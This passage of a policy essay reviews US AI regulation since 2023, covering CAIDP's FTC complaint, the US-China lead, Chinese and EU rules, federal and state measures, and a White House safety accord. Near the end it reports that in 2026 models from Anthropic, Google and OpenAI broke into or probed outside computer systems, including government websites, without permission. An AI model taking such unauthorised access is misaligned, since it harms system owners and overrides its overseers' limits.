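Hickok's group, CAIDP, soon tried to use existing law against the developer of a base model. On 30 March 2023 it filed a complaint about OpenAI with the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices. CAIDP asked the commission to investigate the company and stop further commercial releases of GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. In July 2023, news outlets reported that the commission was investigating OpenAI over possible harm to consumers. It is unclear whether CAIDP's complaint prompted the investigation or how it ended.

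CAIDP also objected to how Congress was learning about AI. In June 2023 Hickok, her CAIDP colleague Marc Rotenberg, and the youth group Encode Justice wrote to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader. They supported his wish for bipartisan legislation but opposed his plan for off-the-record meetings. Schumer later held nine closed-door "AI Insight Forums".

Hickok and Rotenberg returned to this dispute in their article of 30 November 2026, after Democrats had won back the Senate. They quote Hickok's 2023 testimony that the country lacked guardrails and argue that it is now further behind. They write that the forums led to a report that emphasised funding and contained little on guardrails. They also argue that the secrecy helped cause AI bills to fail, because the press and public never learned enough to see why the bills were needed.

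That last claim is hard to establish. Schumer blamed Republicans for walking away from negotiations, and Hickok and Rotenberg do not show that open meetings would have kept Republicans negotiating. A public hearing does not guarantee much discussion of regulation either. At the 8 March 2023 hearing, only one member asked Hickok about the rules she wanted. But anyone can still read her answer, whereas the Senate has released no comprehensive record of the nine forums.

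## Where they disagreed, and what has happened since

Schmidt and Hickok agreed that companies should disclose more about how their algorithms work. Both also supported public computing power for AI research, for which a federal task force had just proposed $2.6 billion over six years. The National Science Foundation began a pilot of this program in January 2024, partly with computing time that technology companies donated.

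They also agreed that the government needed more people who understood AI. Progress has been uneven. The Trump administration closed 18F, a federal team of software specialists, in March 2025. That December it announced a Tech Force to bring about 1,000 technologists into agencies for two years. The program is somewhat like the academy Schmidt wanted, but it doesn't include a school.

Schmidt and Hickok disagreed about when to regulate AI, and about whether the rules should apply not just to online platforms but to any organisation whose software helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a home.

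### Would rules cost the United States its lead?

David Sacks, formerly Trump's "AI czar", warned in June 2026 that overregulation could make the US lose its lead of six to nine months, according to *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* (Moriarty, 2026). Schmidt had only implied that overregulation carried this risk.

Independent measurements show an American lead in the same range. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. The gap had ranged from four to 14 months, and every model at the frontier in that period was American.

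Whether the lead has shrunk depends on the measure. Stanford's AI Index for 2025 compared the best American and Chinese chatbots using ratings from people who didn't know which model had written each answer. The American advantage fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. Schmidt's estimates fell too. But Sacks had put the lead at three to six months in June 2025, so by his estimates it grew over the following year. Their estimates are rough guesses about a lead that keeps changing, and a difference of a few months between two of them doesn't mean much.

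Still, China closed much of the distance on the Stanford measure while the United States had no general federal AI law. A law that didn't exist can't have caused that. It would be a mistake to conclude that a law would have been harmless, though, because at least three other things affect the gap:

- **Chips.** Washington keeps changing the export controls that Schmidt had praised. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China its H200, a much stronger chip than the ones previously allowed.
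- **Open research.** Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, in 2017. Anyone in Beijing could read the paper.
- **Distillation.** A company can train its model on a stronger model's outputs and so copy some of its abilities cheaply. Anthropic alleged in February 2026 that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic competes with those companies, so it has an interest in the charge.

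How much regulation would slow American AI companies also depends on the rule. Suppose Congress made every developer wait 30 days for safety tests before releasing a model. With a seven-month lead, American users would get new models about six months before comparable Chinese ones, instead of seven. The delay would not grow with each release if companies kept training their next models during the tests. A rule that stopped training would shrink the lead more. A rule that made a bank explain why its software rejected a customer would cost the bank something but hardly affect the race with China.

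Much of what Hickok asked for was of that last kind, so Sacks's warning is a weak argument against it, though a stronger one against a licensing system in which officials could delay a model indefinitely.

### How China regulates AI

Hickok had mentioned China's "aggressive regulatory strategy" in writing, and China already had two relevant sets of binding rules when she testified. The first, in force since March 2022, covers algorithms that recommend content. Companies must explain the basic principles of these algorithms to the public and let users switch off recommendations based on their personal profiles. They may not use algorithms to charge customers unreasonably different prices. The second, from January 2023, covers synthetic images, audio, video and text. It requires labels on content that could mislead people and makes providers verify users' identities.

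These rules look a lot like Schmidt's three proposals for platforms, which concerned the origin of content, the identity of users and the publication of algorithms. China, the competitor he worried about, had already imposed the rules on its own companies when he asked Congress for similar duties. The purposes differ, since the Chinese government also uses identity checks and algorithm filings to control political speech.

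China added rules for generative AI in August 2023. A company offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. The chatbot must uphold "core socialist values", and its developer must take steps to prevent discrimination. The rules exempt research and products that aren't offered to the Chinese public.

The Chinese government also worried about the burden of these rules. Its April 2023 draft would have made companies guarantee that their training data was accurate, but the final text only requires them to take effective measures to improve its accuracy.

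China's example shows that Hickok was right that a country can impose binding rules and still catch up. It counts against the simple version of the race argument, in which any binding rule that applies before release means losing to the other side. It gives less support to the particular rules she wanted, because a government that can quietly relax enforcement for a favoured company isn't a model of accountability.

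### Does Europe show that regulators fall behind?

Schmidt quipped that Europe would "lead in regulation and, therefore, not lead in anything else". Europe plainly trailed in AI, but by saying "therefore" he was claiming that regulation was the reason.

According to Stanford's AI Index, European institutions produced three notable AI models in 2024, against 40 from the United States and 15 from China. The European Union's AI Act can't have directly caused this gap. It was still a proposal in March 2023, became law in August 2024, and its first bans took effect in February 2025. Companies may have held back because they expected the Act, but Europe's weakness in technology is much older than the Act.

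Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, described that weakness in *The Future of European Competitiveness* (2024). Only four of the world's 50 largest technology companies were European. Nearly 30% of the European start-ups that reached a value of $1 billion between 2008 and 2021 moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States. Draghi blamed a shortage of venture capital and a market split along national lines, which makes it harder for a company in Lyon to expand across Europe than for one in Ohio to expand across America.

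He blamed regulation too, and there is decent evidence for that part. Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), studied Google's app store before and after the EU's 2018 privacy law took effect. About a third of the apps disappeared, and the rate of new releases fell by half. Some of the lost apps probably had little value, but a fall that large suggests that compliance costs also stopped some useful products. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including the AI developer Mistral, asked the EU to pause the AI Act for two years.

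The EU AI Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software for hiring or judging creditworthiness, were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, partly because the technical standards companies would need weren't ready. In 2026 the European Parliament and member states agreed to delay the duties until December 2027 for most of these systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. These duties are the part of the Act closest to Hickok's request, and because they were delayed, there is no evidence yet of how well they work.

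Other parts do apply. Since August 2025, makers of general-purpose models have had to document them and publish summaries of their training data. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's code of practice for meeting these duties, but Meta refused. This partly bears out Hickok's prediction that Europe, as first mover, would "set the rules of the road" for the industry.

Connolly thought Congress might draw lessons from Europe, including "things not to do", and the delay is one of those. European legislators decided which systems to cover before anyone had settled how a company would show that it complied. Hickok's goals also left that unsettled, and an American law based on them could face the same delay.

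### What became of Hickok's requests

Hickok had asked for more hearings, including testimony from people whom AI had harmed, and Mace's subcommittee held several. In March 2024 it heard from Dorota Mani, whose teenage daughter was a victim of fake nude images at her New Jersey high school. Other hearings dealt with the executive branch. *White House Policy on AI* (House Oversight Committee, 2023) records one held on 6 December 2023, five weeks after Joe Biden signed a broad executive order on AI. The subcommittee gave its hearing of 21 March 2024 a less neutral title, *White House Overreach on AI* (House Oversight Committee, 2024).

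Hickok's request for rules on how federal agencies use AI had the clearest result. The Office of Management and Budget published a draft in November 2023 and took public comments, which she had also wanted. The final memo, in March 2024, required agencies to test systems that affected people's rights or safety, look for discrimination, and tell people when AI had contributed to a decision against them. In April 2025, the Trump administration replaced it with a memo that keeps testing, monitoring, human oversight and a way to appeal, but drops the specific duties on discrimination and notice. Hickok got perhaps two-thirds of what she wanted from these rules, which cover only the government's own systems.

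Hickok had less success in getting a new agency. Congress created neither the one Ted Lieu proposed nor the Algorithmic Safety Bureau. The closest equivalent is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its current name in 2025. It tests models that companies agree to share, but has no power of its own to stop a release.

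Congress did not pass a general statute either. Biden's executive order had required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests, but Trump revoked it in January 2025. In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, offered a draft bill that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A Senate draft would also have overridden state laws, but it would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). By the end of September, the Senate talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bill before the election, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks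 stall out in Senate* (2026).

That month, two senators asked for unanimous consent, which lets the Senate pass a bill quickly unless a senator objects. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, wanted every advanced model sold in the country to have a kill switch controlled by the company. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected on 16 September. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks first. Kennedy refused because another study could cause more delay, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

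On 29 September Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, tried to pass an AI risk management and security bill in the same way, but Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected (Belmore 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Neither bill got a vote, so the objections don't show what a majority of the Senate thinks. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, and Smith thinks the change could bring a federal standard (2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*).

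### States and a voluntary accord

State legislatures have regulated AI where Congress has not, though mostly to address a different problem from the one Hickok raised. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all deal with severe harm from the most advanced models. In *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster says the Illinois law is the first to require yearly independent audits of the largest developers.

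The White House chose a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026, the day Cruz blocked Warner's bill, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The accord had no dates until a meeting on 3 December.

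| Measure | Main duties | Timing | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 | Yes |
| New York RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 | Yes |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly independent audits | Law takes effect in 2027, audits start in 2028 | Yes |
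| White House accord | Form a safety team and hire an outside auditor | By 31 December 2026 | No |
| White House accord | Adopt minimum standards for internal controls; aim to hold a board committee review | By 31 January 2027 | No |

Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the accord sets no date for the auditors to finish. This is a weakness because a company could keep its promise by hiring an auditor on 31 December and then have no audit to show for years.

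None of these measures would do much for a job applicant rejected by faulty software. California's No Robo Bosses Act, from September 2026, comes closer. It stops employers from leaving decisions about discipline and firing to AI alone, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That rule protects employees, while Hickok's example was job applicants.

### Did correction come in time?

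Two episodes from 2026 put Schmidt's plan to "work on the edges where you have misuse" to a fair test.

In her written testimony, Hickok warned that people were using fake sexual images to harass and silence women. Congress responded roughly as Schmidt would have advised. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. It also gave platforms a year to set up a system for removing such images within 48 hours of a request.

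Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress women and children in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. X restricted the feature in mid-January, after Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, so the company was evidently able to limit what the tool did. The federal law punished people who published the images and would soon make platforms remove them, but it did not require anyone to test the tool before release. The people in those pictures would have been better off with Hickok's order than with Schmidt's.

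The other episode involved no malicious user. In September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI disclosed that their models had broken into or probed outside computer systems without permission. OpenAI's models had reached American and Australian government websites. Lau and colleagues also cite a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing so that releases could stay on schedule.

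OpenAI soon paused training of its most capable models and announced that it would not release its newest one, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns. The companies then faced December deadlines under the accord. By the end of the month they must announce how they will put controls in place to "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

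This is correction, and Schmidt could fairly say it came before any known catastrophe. But it came after the break-ins, and it depended on companies choosing to stop. After Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to slow down, four paying customers of AI chatbots filed a proposed class action accusing them, along with Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, of breaking antitrust law by coordinating. Whatever the suit's merits, the companies would have a much easier defence if Congress had ordered the slowdown.
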